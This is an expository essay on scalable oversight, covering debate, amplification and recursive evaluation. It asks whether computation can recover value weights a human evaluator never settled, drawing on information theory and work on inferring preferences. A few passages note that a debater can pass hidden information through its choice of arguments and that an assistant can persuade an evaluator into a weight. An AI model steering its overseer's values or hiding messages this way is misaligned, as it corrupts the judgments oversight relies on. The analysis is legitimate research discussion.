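# Whether Computation Can Recover Value Judgments That a Human Evaluator Lacks

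## What it means for an evaluator to lack a value judgment

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments, usually through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and further training pushes the system toward answers that the reward model scores highly. This works only as far as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as answers grow longer and more technical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check against what the client wanted.

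Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to overcome the limits of human evaluators, often by using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. These systems can find facts and do calculations, but it is disputed whether they can also recover a judgment about what is better when the person has not made one. The person may already have an answer that the procedure finds, or the procedure may be supplying one.

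### Judging with help

In recursive evaluation, a human judges with the help of AI systems that learned from earlier, simpler human judgments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a user trains a first agent by rating its work directly. That agent then helps the user rate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. In one example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing every draft would take the user too long, so helper agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, and the user rates the book with their help. The base evaluator is the unaided human whose judgments train the first agent. The human does a smaller share of the work as more agents are added, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes in earlier agents lead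 to large ones in later agents.

Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones, answering each, and combining the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) based a training method on it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human picks the subquestions, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the human combines their answers into a final one. The system then learns to give that final answer by itself, so it can help more in the next round. If all goes well, the trained system approximates a very large team of copies of the human. Christiano and colleagues tested this loop on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. They therefore showed that the loop can train a system but, as they acknowledge, did not test whether people can split up real questions.

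*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for rival answers before a human judge. Each system states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and so on until one side has nothing left to say. The judge has to follow only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose, rather than survey every argument about both places.

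### Facts and values in one rating

A factual question is one whose answer does not depend on what anyone values, such as how long the passport service takes. A value question asks what is better, or how much something should count, once the facts are known. The two can look alike in practice. In a longer version of the vacation debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), one system complains that Bali is too hot, and the other answers that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. This answer reports a preference, even though it sounds as factual as the passport time, and a debater can truthfully report a preference only if the traveller has one.

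Ordinary ratings do not separate facts from value judgments. Irving and Askell point out that a rater who marks statements as better or worse will be responding to both factual and value-laden components. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about decomposition, where the notion of a good answer is only implicit in how the human combines the sub-answers, which usually involves both facts and value judgments. This mixture is also a reason to keep people in the process. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the subjective or fuzzy descriptions of many tasks as a reason for human verification.

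Suppose a hospital has to choose between two plans for reorganizing its wards. Each plan gets a score for lives saved, for waiting time (a higher score means a shorter wait) and for how close patients stay to their families. The evaluator gives lives saved a weight of 2, waiting time a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of *w*.

| | Lives saved (weight 2) | Waiting time (weight 1) | Closeness to family (weight *w*) | Total |
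|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Plan B | 6 | 5 | 8 | 17 + 8*w* |

Plan B wins only if 17 + 8*w* is more than 24, that is, if *w* exceeds 0.875. The scores are matters of fact, or at least of forecast, while the weights are matters of value. If she reports only "B is better", her rating combines the two, and a model trained on it can't distinguish a strong concern for families from an overestimate of how many lives B will save.

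Few real judgments are weighted sums. Irving and colleagues worry about how a debate should combine different lines of evidence. They expect their procedure to work when the combination is simple, such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. The advantage of a weighted sum is that it reduces everything in dispute to one number.

### Four ways to lack the judgment

Now suppose the evaluator cannot say, or cannot reliably say, which plan is better. This can come about in quite different ways.

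The evaluator may not know the scores. Suppose her *w* is 0.5, so that by her own values A is the better plan, with a total of 24 to B's 21. If someone has told her that A scores only 8 on lives saved, she calculates 20 for A and picks B. An assistant that finds the right score corrects her judgment without changing her values.

An evaluator may know every score and every weight but still be unable to do the sum. This is unlikely with three criteria, but a real plan could affect thousands of patients over decades, in ways that interact. The answer then follows from things she already accepts, but she lacks the computing power to work it out.

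She may have a third weight that she has never stated or been asked about. If she were offered pairs of plans that differed only in waiting time and closeness, she would reliably give up one point of waiting time for one point of closeness and no less. Her *w* is then 1, B totals 25, and B is better by a point, although nobody has ever said so. A weight like this is an implicit value, one that a person's existing attitudes or dispositions determine.

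Or she may have no settled third weight. After an afternoon with a dying patient's daughter she would say 1.5, which gives B 29. After an afternoon with the mortality figures she would say 0.5, which gives B 21. Nothing else in her attitudes marks one of those afternoons as the one that got her right. (An unsettled weight need not leave the choice unsettled. If every number she might give lay between 1 and 3, B would win on all of them. The trouble starts when the range straddles 0.875.)

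It can be hard to tell whether an evaluator has a weight she hasn't stated or hasn't settled on one. In both cases she says that she has never thought about it, but will give a number if pressed. An AI system that has learned to predict her will also give a number in both cases, and the number alone doesn't show whether she already had a weight.

When an evaluator lacks scores or arithmetic, the oversight problem is an ordinary one, because somebody can in principle check the help they receive. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system rate 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. The majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time and the AI system 87.7%. A combination that passed the system's low-confidence cases to people, who also saw its search results and evidence, reached 91.3%. Calculating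 these figures requires correct labels to compare against. The labels came from other, high-quality human raters, so they only approximate the truth, but there is a fact about whether each sentence is accurate for them to approximate.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) builds the same assumption into an experimental design called sandwiching. Non-experts work with an AI system that knows more than they do, and experts come in only at the end to judge how well the non-experts did. In the first trial, a ready-made answer key stood in for the experts, and people using a chatbot beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 percentage points. It is hard to say who the expert would be for the third weight. A physician can correct the evaluator on mortality and a statistician can correct her on the sum, but neither can tell her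 that her *w* is 0.5.

There is the same gap between the tasks that motivate recursive methods and the tasks used to test them. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) note that tasks with subjective or complex standards, such as business strategy, are more common than tasks with a clear right answer, but they test their method on multiple-choice exam questions. On school mathematics, people were right 66.29% of the time when they answered directly, 82.50% when they critiqued a pair of answers, 90.62% when they critiqued a pair of those critiques, and 93.75% one level higher. Part of the gain comes from more work going into each answer, since a majority vote over direct answers, matched for effort, was right 85.94% of the time. The results are encouraging for exam questions, but the experiment could not have measured accuracy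 on questions without an answer key.

The researchers who proposed debate saw this early. Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and they allow that someone could believe debate works there and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Irving and Askell say that without a source of truth apart from the debate, nobody can measure whether the debate found the correct answer. This describes the problem well when the evaluator has settled on a weight but not stated it, but if the weight is unsettled, the evaluator may hold no correct answer to measure against.

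Irving and Askell list four reasons why people answer value questions badly: bias, lack of domain knowledge, limited cognitive capacity, and variation between communities in what counts as correct. Lack of knowledge describes the evaluator without the scores, and limited capacity describes the evaluator who cannot do the sum. Bias could distort any step. None of the four describes the evaluator with no settled weight, and the omission seems deliberate, since Irving and Askell say they still believe a right answer exists in all these cases. Irving and colleagues similarly class a debater's argument that Alaska and Bali are "too dissimilar to compare" as an admission of ignorance. But if the traveller has no settled way of trading warmth against wilderness, there is no answer for the debater to be ignorant of.

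### Three views of the third weight

Many proposals handle a missing judgment by idealization, which replaces the judgment a person actually makes with the one she would make under better conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* targets the feedback a human would give if she understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. Understanding the reasons would give the hospital evaluator the scores, and unlimited reflection would let her compute the sum, but it is less clear how reflection would affect *w*.

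Reflection might end in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her particular judgments and her general principles until they fit one another. The evaluator may hold as a principle that saving lives comes before comfort, and also judge that this hospital should not let people die far from their families. If the two conflict over plans A and B, she revises one or both until nothing conflicts. Irving and Askell, whose definition of human values already includes correction by reflection, use the term more loosely. They mean the answer a person would give if she had her biases pointed out, had access to all the world's knowledge, and could think for as long as she liked. They also say it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for actual humans.

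On the extraction view, reflection and computation bring out values the person already holds. The evaluator's *w* exists before anyone asks about it, so a procedure can be right or wrong about it. Much technical work assumes something of this kind. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) state the assumption openly in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, writing that scalable oversight takes our true preferences to be a function that is hard for us to compute and easy for an AI system. They doubt that computing power will be the main advantage of AI systems and expect the advantage to come more from having learned facts about the world that humans have not. On either account the human lacks computation or facts but already has the function, including its weights. Leike and colleagues likewise start from a user with only an implicit understanding of her objective and assume that, with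 enough model capacity and the right training, a system can extract her intentions from data.

On the construction view, reflection and computation create at least some of the values they deliver. The evaluator who finishes a long session with an AI assistant holding a *w* of 1.2 may hold it sincerely and be glad of it, but she did not necessarily have it beforehand, and a different session might have left her with 0.6. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden against the idea that a human is a perfectly rational being inside an "error-prone psychological shell". If there is no such being, removing the errors may not uncover a weight. The assistant could also change her judgment without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it, and a person with no settled weight would seem to have little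 basis for resisting that influence.

The formal theory of debate does not need to settle whether a judgment is extracted or constructed. It models a task as a computation that occasionally queries a human for a judgment, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the theory treats these judgments as defining what is correct. If a query is about how much weight to give closeness to family, any number the evaluator gives is correct by definition, even one she made up on the spot.

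On the realist view, some truths about value do not depend on the person, so the weight of closeness has a correct value, or a correct range, whatever the evaluator thinks now or would think after reflection. Factual and value questions still differ on this view, but the difference is in what they are about, since some value questions would also have answers that do not depend on what anyone values. Irving and Askell distinguish actions that humans consider good from actions that are good in an objective and universal sense. They note that whether the latter exist is debated, and say that in any case this sense of good is not yet available as a target for training. A realist can accept that the evaluator has no settled weight, and even that she would have invented one on reflection, and still hold that 0.5 is a mistake.

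## What computation can add to the information a person supplies

Whichever of these views is right, a developer with enough computing power might hope to work out the third weight from what the evaluator has already said. Information theory strictly limits how much the developer can recover this way. But that limit is for an observer who can calculate anything, so computation could still give a good deal of help to people who can't.

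### The data processing inequality

*V* is the value in question, here the evaluator's third weight or the ranking of the two plans that follows from it. *X* is everything she has supplied, such as ratings, comparisons and comments. *Z* is whatever a computer produces from *X*, such as an average of her ratings or a simulation of her thinking about them for a century.

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty before the toss, and a fact the observer already knows has none. The uncertainty of *V*, called its entropy H(*V*), is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over the possible values of *V*, where *p* is the probability of each. H(*V*|*X*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *X*. The mutual information, I(*V*;*X*) = H(*V*) − H(*V*|*X*), is the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about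 *V* on average. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* uses mutual information to measure how much a debate discloses to its judge.

The data processing inequality holds that if *Z* depends on *V* only through *X*, then

I(*V*;*Z*) ≤ I(*V*;*X*).

The condition means that once *X* is fixed, *Z* doesn't depend on *V*. The computer may use random numbers, run for any length of time and draw on general knowledge, provided that none of this gives information about the evaluator's weight that *X* doesn't already give.

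The inequality follows from counting the information that *X* and *Z* together give about *V* in two ways. Counting *X* first gives I(*V*;*X*), and *Z* then adds nothing, because of the condition. Counting *Z* first gives I(*V*;*Z*) plus whatever *X* adds, which can't be negative. Both counts give the same total, so I(*V*;*Z*) can't be larger than I(*V*;*X*).

Suppose the hospital evaluator has answered many questions about lives saved and waiting time, and that given those answers her third weight is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If it is 0, plan B loses to plan A, 17 to 24. If it is 2, B totals 33 and wins. The ranking is uncertain by exactly 1 bit. A program could summarize her answers, look for contradictions in them or write a long essay in her voice without reducing this uncertainty, because each output is equally likely under either weight. Even a persuasive essay for B would be no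 evidence that B is better by her values.

One more question could settle whether closeness has a weight of 0 or 2. Would she give up one point of waiting time, which has a weight of 1, for one point of closeness? She would only if closeness has a weight of 2, so an accurate answer removes the full one bit of uncertainty.

### Bringing in new information

Data about other people can also help. Suppose that among people who answered the earlier questions as she did, nine in ten had a third weight of 2 and the rest had a weight of 0. If we take 0.9 as the probability that her weight is 2, the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits, so the data have supplied about 0.53 bits. This doesn't violate the inequality, because *Z* now depends on data from other people as well as her answers. If her weight is 0, the system will still choose B,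 and her answers will contain no evidence against that choice. A language model trained on millions of people's opinions runs the same risk whenever it predicts what one person would say.

Several recent papers apply the same limit to AI systems. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) argues that no amount of reasoning can give a model more information about the correct version of a piece of work than its parameters and input already contain. Generating many attempts and keeping the best doesn't help if the model is too unlikely to produce a correct one. The way past both limits is an outside observation, such as a software test result. For a missing weight, that observation would presumably have to come from the evaluator.

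*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) expresses the limit as a score, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes. In the hospital case, the score is 0 if the evaluator's answers are the only input and about 0.53 if the input includes the data on similar people. Larger models, more training data and more computing power can't raise the score, because the missing context is still not in the input. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, reaches a related conclusion about searching through possible labels for unlabelled data. Even with very fast computation, the search still needs informative labels or prior assumptions, and people still have to specify the objective.

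*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the argument to human values. It describes feedback as a chain in which a person's values shape her judgments and her judgments shape the feedback she gives. Each link can lose information, so the feedback conveys no more about her values than the lower-capacity link can carry. Suppose a person might have any of 256 equally likely sets of values, each of which calls for a different action. Telling them apart takes 8 bits. If her feedback conveys at most 3 bits, Cao's bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − (3 + 1)/8, or one half. Adding labels doesn't lower this minimum as long as the capacity of the feedback channel stays fixed, but better questions might, if they let her feedback convey more about her values.

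What a learner can find out from a teacher depends as much on which questions it asks as on how many. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, studies a learner that asks a teacher yes-or-no questions and has to decide when it can do without the teacher. One of Lu's examples amounts to guessing the positions of three switches by asking whether an odd number of switches in some group are on. Suppose the learner asks about the first and second switches, then the first and third, then the second and third, and the answers are no, yes and yes. The third answer follows from the first two, so two arrangements still fit: the first two switches are on and the third is off, or only the third is on. Asking about the first switch alone would decide between them.

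Lu proves that for rules of this kind, the existing answers determine the answer to a new question exactly when that question is a combination of old ones. Similarly, the hospital evaluator can make any number of comparisons between plans that differ only in lives and waiting time, but they will never combine into a comparison that involves closeness.

An AI system can also predict a person's choices very well while missing something important to that person. In Lu's simulations, one stopping rule let the learner proceed without the teacher once its estimated error was low enough. When only 1% of cases drew on the full range of features, the learner met this standard in 90.67% of trials, with an average error of 0.335%. A stricter rule let the learner proceed only if the teacher's answers settled every possible case. It met that standard in only 4.83% of trials, because the rare features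 seldom appeared. If most choices between hospital plans depend on lives and waiting time, a model could predict the evaluator's choices almost perfectly without having learned anything about how the evaluator values closeness.

### Information that a bounded judge can use

The inequality doesn't account for the time and effort that computation takes. An evaluator might have every score and weight but be unable to do the sum. Her information determines the ranking, so the ranking has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense. But if she had to choose without doing the sum, she would do no better than chance.

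Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that depends on what the observer can compute. They fix the set of prediction methods the observer can use, then compare the best predictions of *Y* those methods can make with and without *X*. The usable information that *X* holds about *Y* is how much *X* lowers the average surprise of the best prediction, measured in bits. If the set contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

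The main example is an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power could break the code, so the encrypted text and the plain text hold the same Shannon information about, say, the sender's plans. An ordinary reader learns almost nothing about those plans until someone decrypts the text, so decryption increases the usable information. Similarly, when an assistant adds up the scores for the hospital evaluator, she gains one bit of usable information about the ranking, though the assistant has learned nothing new about her values.

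Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. They differ mostly in wording, since both accept that the inequality holds for mutual information and that usable information can grow. But the second description helps remind the evaluator that a sum can't include a weight nobody supplied.

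AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by playing against itself, looks like a harder case. It started from the rules and no human games, and became better than any human. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that Shannon's theory seems to imply it learned almost nothing, since the rules and the learning method are both short. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Roughly, it is the size of the model that describes the data most compactly within a fixed computing budget, leaving out whatever looks random to such an observer. Computation can increase epiplexity, and so can a change in the order of the data. (An evaluator with limited time might likewise learn different things from the dying patient's daughter and the mortality figures depending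 on which came first.)

Self-play can produce so much from the rules of Go because those rules determine who has won any finished game, and therefore which moves are best, even if finding those moves takes an enormous amount of play. Simulated reflection couldn't produce a third weight in the same way, because the evaluator's answers about lives and waiting time don't determine how much closeness counts. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures structure regardless of its relevance to a particular task. A system could extract a great deal of structure from her answers without finding any that bears on closeness.

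### How far debate extends a judge

The best-known result on how much a limited judge can settle with help comes from Irving and colleagues. In their model of debate, a simple algorithm replaces the human judge. It reads a statement and returns "true" or "false", and it must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters can have unlimited computing power.

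"AI Safety via Debate" proves that, with optimal play and a suitable polynomial-time judge, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in games with a limited number of moves. A judge who only checks a single system's answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, which researchers widely believe is smaller than PSPACE.

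The proof relies on an older result that every question in PSPACE can be written in this form: is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, such that a quick final check comes out true? One debater chooses the moves, the other chooses the replies, and the judge carries out only the final check. If the answer is yes, the first debater can win against any replies, and if it is no, the second can win against any moves.

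Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the numbers below 8 and those from 8 to 15, and she claims four and three. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. She divides that range again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15. After two more divisions she is committed to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Each doubling of the range adds only one step, so a hundred steps would cover a range far too large for anyone to search.

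The judge does not have to read the whole exchange either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many places in the transcript a judge has to inspect. For a class of problems slightly broader than PSPACE, that number grows only logarithmically with the problem's size, so doubling the size adds at most a roughly fixed number of inspections.

All this depends on a reliable final check. The check in the prime example is reliable because 15 is either prime or it isn't. A debate about the hospital plans could narrow thousands of forecasts down to a single disputed number that the evaluator can check. But it could also end with the question of whether a point of closeness is worth a point of waiting time, and the theorem also takes her answer to that question as given. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't claim that human judges satisfy the assumptions.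 They suggest there is some threshold of judging ability above which debate works well, and say only experiments can show whether people reach it.

In their own experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, committed to their answers and then chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The debate helped because the debaters had information that the judge lacked and the rules prevented them from lying about a pixel. Irving and colleagues remark that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate about the third weight is equally useless unless the evaluator herself can reveal the weight.

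*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can also pass the judge information about an unrelated matter by choosing among winning arguments, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Even if the verdict on the forecasts were correct, a debater could still have nudged the evaluator towards one weight.

### Cases an evaluator cannot tell apart

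An evaluator may also fail to notice a difference between two plans. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation around this possibility. The theory sorts everything an evaluator might see into cells whose members look the same to her. Together, these cells form her partition. Since her verdict depends only on what she perceives, she must give the same verdict to every member of a cell.

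In Mahran's worked example, a judge grades solutions to problems. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can distinguish only ten cases, because a valid and a flawed solution share each answer. A more detailed scoring guide based on the final answer doesn't help. Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning lets the pair distinguish all twenty. In general, another observer adds information to an evaluation only if it distinguishes two cases that the existing observers confuse, so ten AI critics that all overlook the same difference are no better than one at detecting it.

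If the hospital evaluator received only the scores for lives and waiting time, plans that differed only in closeness would look identical to her. An assistant could let her see the difference by adding the closeness column. She could hardly have discovered it herself, since, as Mahran shows, she can't tell from her separate impressions of two cases she confuses that they differ. But seeing the difference wouldn't be enough for her to know how much it should count. Mahran says that telling cases apart is necessary for judging them well but not sufficient.

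The theory treats perception as exact, though people notice differences by degrees and may overlook one they noticed days earlier. It also ignores how much computation a system needs, as Shannon's theory does, so a system that merely copies its input counts as perceiving every distinction. Mahran's proof that an evaluator who confuses two cases must get at least one of them wrong assumes that no single response is correct for both. With a value question, people may disagree about that assumption. For example, someone who treats two plans as equal because closeness doesn't matter to her has not necessarily missed anything.

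### Changing what counts as the source

So far *X* has meant the answers the evaluator has actually given. Her response function consists of the answers she would give to every possible question in every possible setting, and it holds far more information than any interview. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits, while her answers to 300 such questions, each asked in ten different settings, could carry up to 3,000 bits.

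The limit changes if the source is the evaluator's response function rather than her answers. If she has an implicit weight, her response function determines it, and the uncertainty about it falls from 1 bit to none. Defenders of the extraction view can therefore accept the inequality and still say that the recovered value was already in the person, even though it wasn't in her answers.

The trouble is getting access to it. An AI system learns to simulate her replies from the answers she gave and from data about other people, so the simulated replies can't hold more information about her weight than those sources do. A million simulated conversations with her about dying patients might give a very precise estimate of what the model predicts she would say, but they wouldn't reduce the 0.47 bits to zero. To learn more, someone would have to ask her, watch what she does, or find other evidence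 about her in particular.

Complete access to her response function might not be enough either. It contains 1.5 for the afternoon with the daughter and 0.5 for the afternoon with the mortality figures, and somebody has to decide which replies express her values. Her behaviour alone may not show which ones do, since a person's biases and preferences together can contain more information than her behaviour does. A moral realist would also count anything that bears on the moral truth as a source of information.

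### Whether there is a value to be uncertain about

The inequality assumes that *V* exists. Cao defines the target as "what humans truly want" and asks how much of it feedback can convey, which leaves out anyone who doesn't yet want anything in particular. The hospital calculation makes the same assumption when it gives each value of the weight a probability of one half.

An evaluator's answer can remove the same amount of uncertainty whether or not she had a settled weight to report. One evaluator might have a settled weight that, as far as an observer knows, is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Another might have no settled weight but, if asked, say 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on whom she has just been talking to. In both cases, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and hearing it removes that uncertainty.

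Suppose each evaluator could answer the question twice, on separate days, with no memory of the first time. The settled evaluator would give the same reply both times, so her first reply would provide 1 bit of information about her second. The other evaluator's first reply would provide none, because her company on one day has no bearing on her company on the next. Repeated questions can therefore give some evidence of whether a weight is settled. But consistent replies might come from asking in the same setting each time, and inconsistent ones from carelessness in reporting a weight the evaluator really has.

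One way to guarantee that *V* exists is to define it as whatever the evaluator would say after a particular process, such as a week spent with both the families and the figures. *V* would then be something to predict, and the inequality would apply to it. But a different week might produce a different *V*, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one week to the other.

The process may also change her weight. Suppose a program tosses a coin to choose a weight, gets 2, and persuades her to adopt it. Her later weight matches the program's output perfectly, so the two share 1 bit of information, none of which was in her original answers. The inequality still holds for any weight she had when she gave those answers. It doesn't apply to the later weight, because the program's output shaped that weight directly, which violates the inequality's condition. Her sincere agreement afterwards would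 look the same whether the program had found a weight she already had or given her a new one.

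## Why a person's behaviour alone does not determine their values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if we knew how a person would respond in every situation, we couldn't tell from that alone which of her responses express her values and which are mistakes.

Machine learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's values from their choices. They look for a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation by the person's own standards. Economists estimate similar models, for example to predict how Danish car buyers would respond to a tax change. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers in both fields assume that people choose to maximize their expected reward, given what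 they believe.

This assumption can work well. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%. Christiano, who helped devise both debate and the decomposition method described earlier, thinks such assumptions are good enough for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or setting policy. People's mistakes in those larger tasks are harder to describe.

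Some ambiguity remains even if people never make mistakes. Doubling the hospital evaluator's weights from 2, 1 and *w* to 4, 2 and 2*w* would not change how she ranks any plans, so this difference is harmless. A single choice of plan B over plan A shows only that *w* is at least 0.875, but more comparisons would narrow the range. Armstrong and Mindermann identify a further ambiguity that arises when the person may be irrational, and no amount of observing the person removes it.

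### Planners and reward functions

A policy is a response function that covers actions as well as answers. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as the result of applying a planner *p* to a reward function *R*. The planner turns the reward function into choices and contains all of the person's reasoning, skill and bias. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person further would add no information.

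Suppose the evaluator's entire policy is to pick plan B over plan A, and a new plan C over plan B. If closeness has a weight of 1, A totals 24 and B totals 25. Suppose C totals 26.

| Planner | Rewards for A, B, C | A or B? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 24, 25, 26 | B | C |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −24, −25, −26 | B | C |
| Indifferent: picks B over A and C over B, whatever the rewards | 0, 0, 0 | B | C |

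All three pairs predict her choices perfectly, but a system that maximized her supposed reward would act very differently depending on which pair it used. If it took her to be rational, it would choose plan C. If it took her to be anti-rational, it would choose plan A, the one she likes least if she is actually rational. With the indifferent planner, it would have no reason to prefer any plan. Her choices don't rule out that she is anti-rational, even though the idea is absurd.

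In general, any policy is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. The policy therefore places no restriction on the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result about a system's loss from acting on the wrong reward function, meaning its shortfall from the best achievable outcome. Whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible under any reward function.

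### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

When many theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. One might hope to use this principle to dismiss the anti-rational evaluator. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy with one short extra step, applying the planner to the reward function, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. But adding a few lines to a program for the policy is enough to produce a strange pair. One such pair is the indifferent planner with zero reward. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Under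 this second pair, even her typing errors are what she wants, so she never makes a mistake. Both pairs are therefore close to the minimum length for a compatible pair.

The anti-rational pair causes a separate problem. A programmer who has a program for the correct planner and reward function can reverse both by adding only two minus signs. Simplicity is therefore little help in distinguishing what a person wants from its exact opposite.

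Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair, the one that people would judge reasonable, is much more complex than the strange ones because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to quantify each of these effects. It would also have to specify what is rational where people disagree about it, as they do between cultures and sometimes within one conversation. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their case is a conjecture, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would already solve most of the problem.

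The proofs also require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the intended pair has the shortest possible code. Occam's razor still fails if it counts running time as well as program length, because the indifferent planner never uses the reward function and so takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself.

### What the missing information is

A shorter argument does not use any measure of complexity. A person's biases and preferences together determine her behaviour, but many combinations of them would produce the same behaviour. The biases and preferences therefore contain more information than the behaviour, even if the behaviour covers every possible situation.

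For example, suppose that ten features of the setting, such as a recent visit to a patient or a number she has just read, affect the evaluator's answers. For each feature, an observer has to decide whether the effect is a bias or a reasonable response. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to decide, and all of them fit the same response function. If they are initially equally likely, identifying the correct one takes 10 bits of information that the response function doesn't contain. By the data processing inequality, no simulation based only on the response function can supply those bits.

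Those bits have to come from normative assumptions, premises about which responses express values and which are mistakes. People must make such assumptions all the time, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs don't come from observation and a preference for simplicity alone.

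### What this means for recursive evaluation

Christiano describes an "easy" version of the problem, in which a developer has unlimited computing power and a full record of what a person would do in any situation, and must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considers even this version unsolved. A perfectly accurate model of the person would only imitate her, mistakes included. To do better than she does, a system must identify which parts of her behaviour to discard, so its success depends mostly on its model of her mistakes.

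Recursive evaluation is meant to do better than the base evaluator, so it needs a rule of this kind too. The rule is easy to overlook because it is usually part of the procedure. Suppose a scheme splits the hospital decision into small questions, which the evaluator answers one at a time. The scheme counts those answers and sets aside her reaction to the whole plan, so someone must have decided that the answers are the better guide when the two disagree. That decision may be sensible when she has to add up thousands of forecasts, but it is less obviously sensible if she only sees how much closeness matters when she pictures the whole ward.

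A developer could ask the evaluator which of her responses to trust, but her reply would be another response that might not be trustworthy. *Normative assumptions* considers training a system on statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths, and objects that the labels are themselves human statements. If other people supply the labels, the system would judge her biases and opinions against theirs.

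The difficulty is greater when the helper can influence the evaluator. Suppose she places a high weight on closeness after a long session with an AI assistant. She may have been rational throughout while her values changed, or her values may have stayed the same while the assistant overrode them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions can fit the same policy, because a full policy includes what she does after someone has manipulated her.

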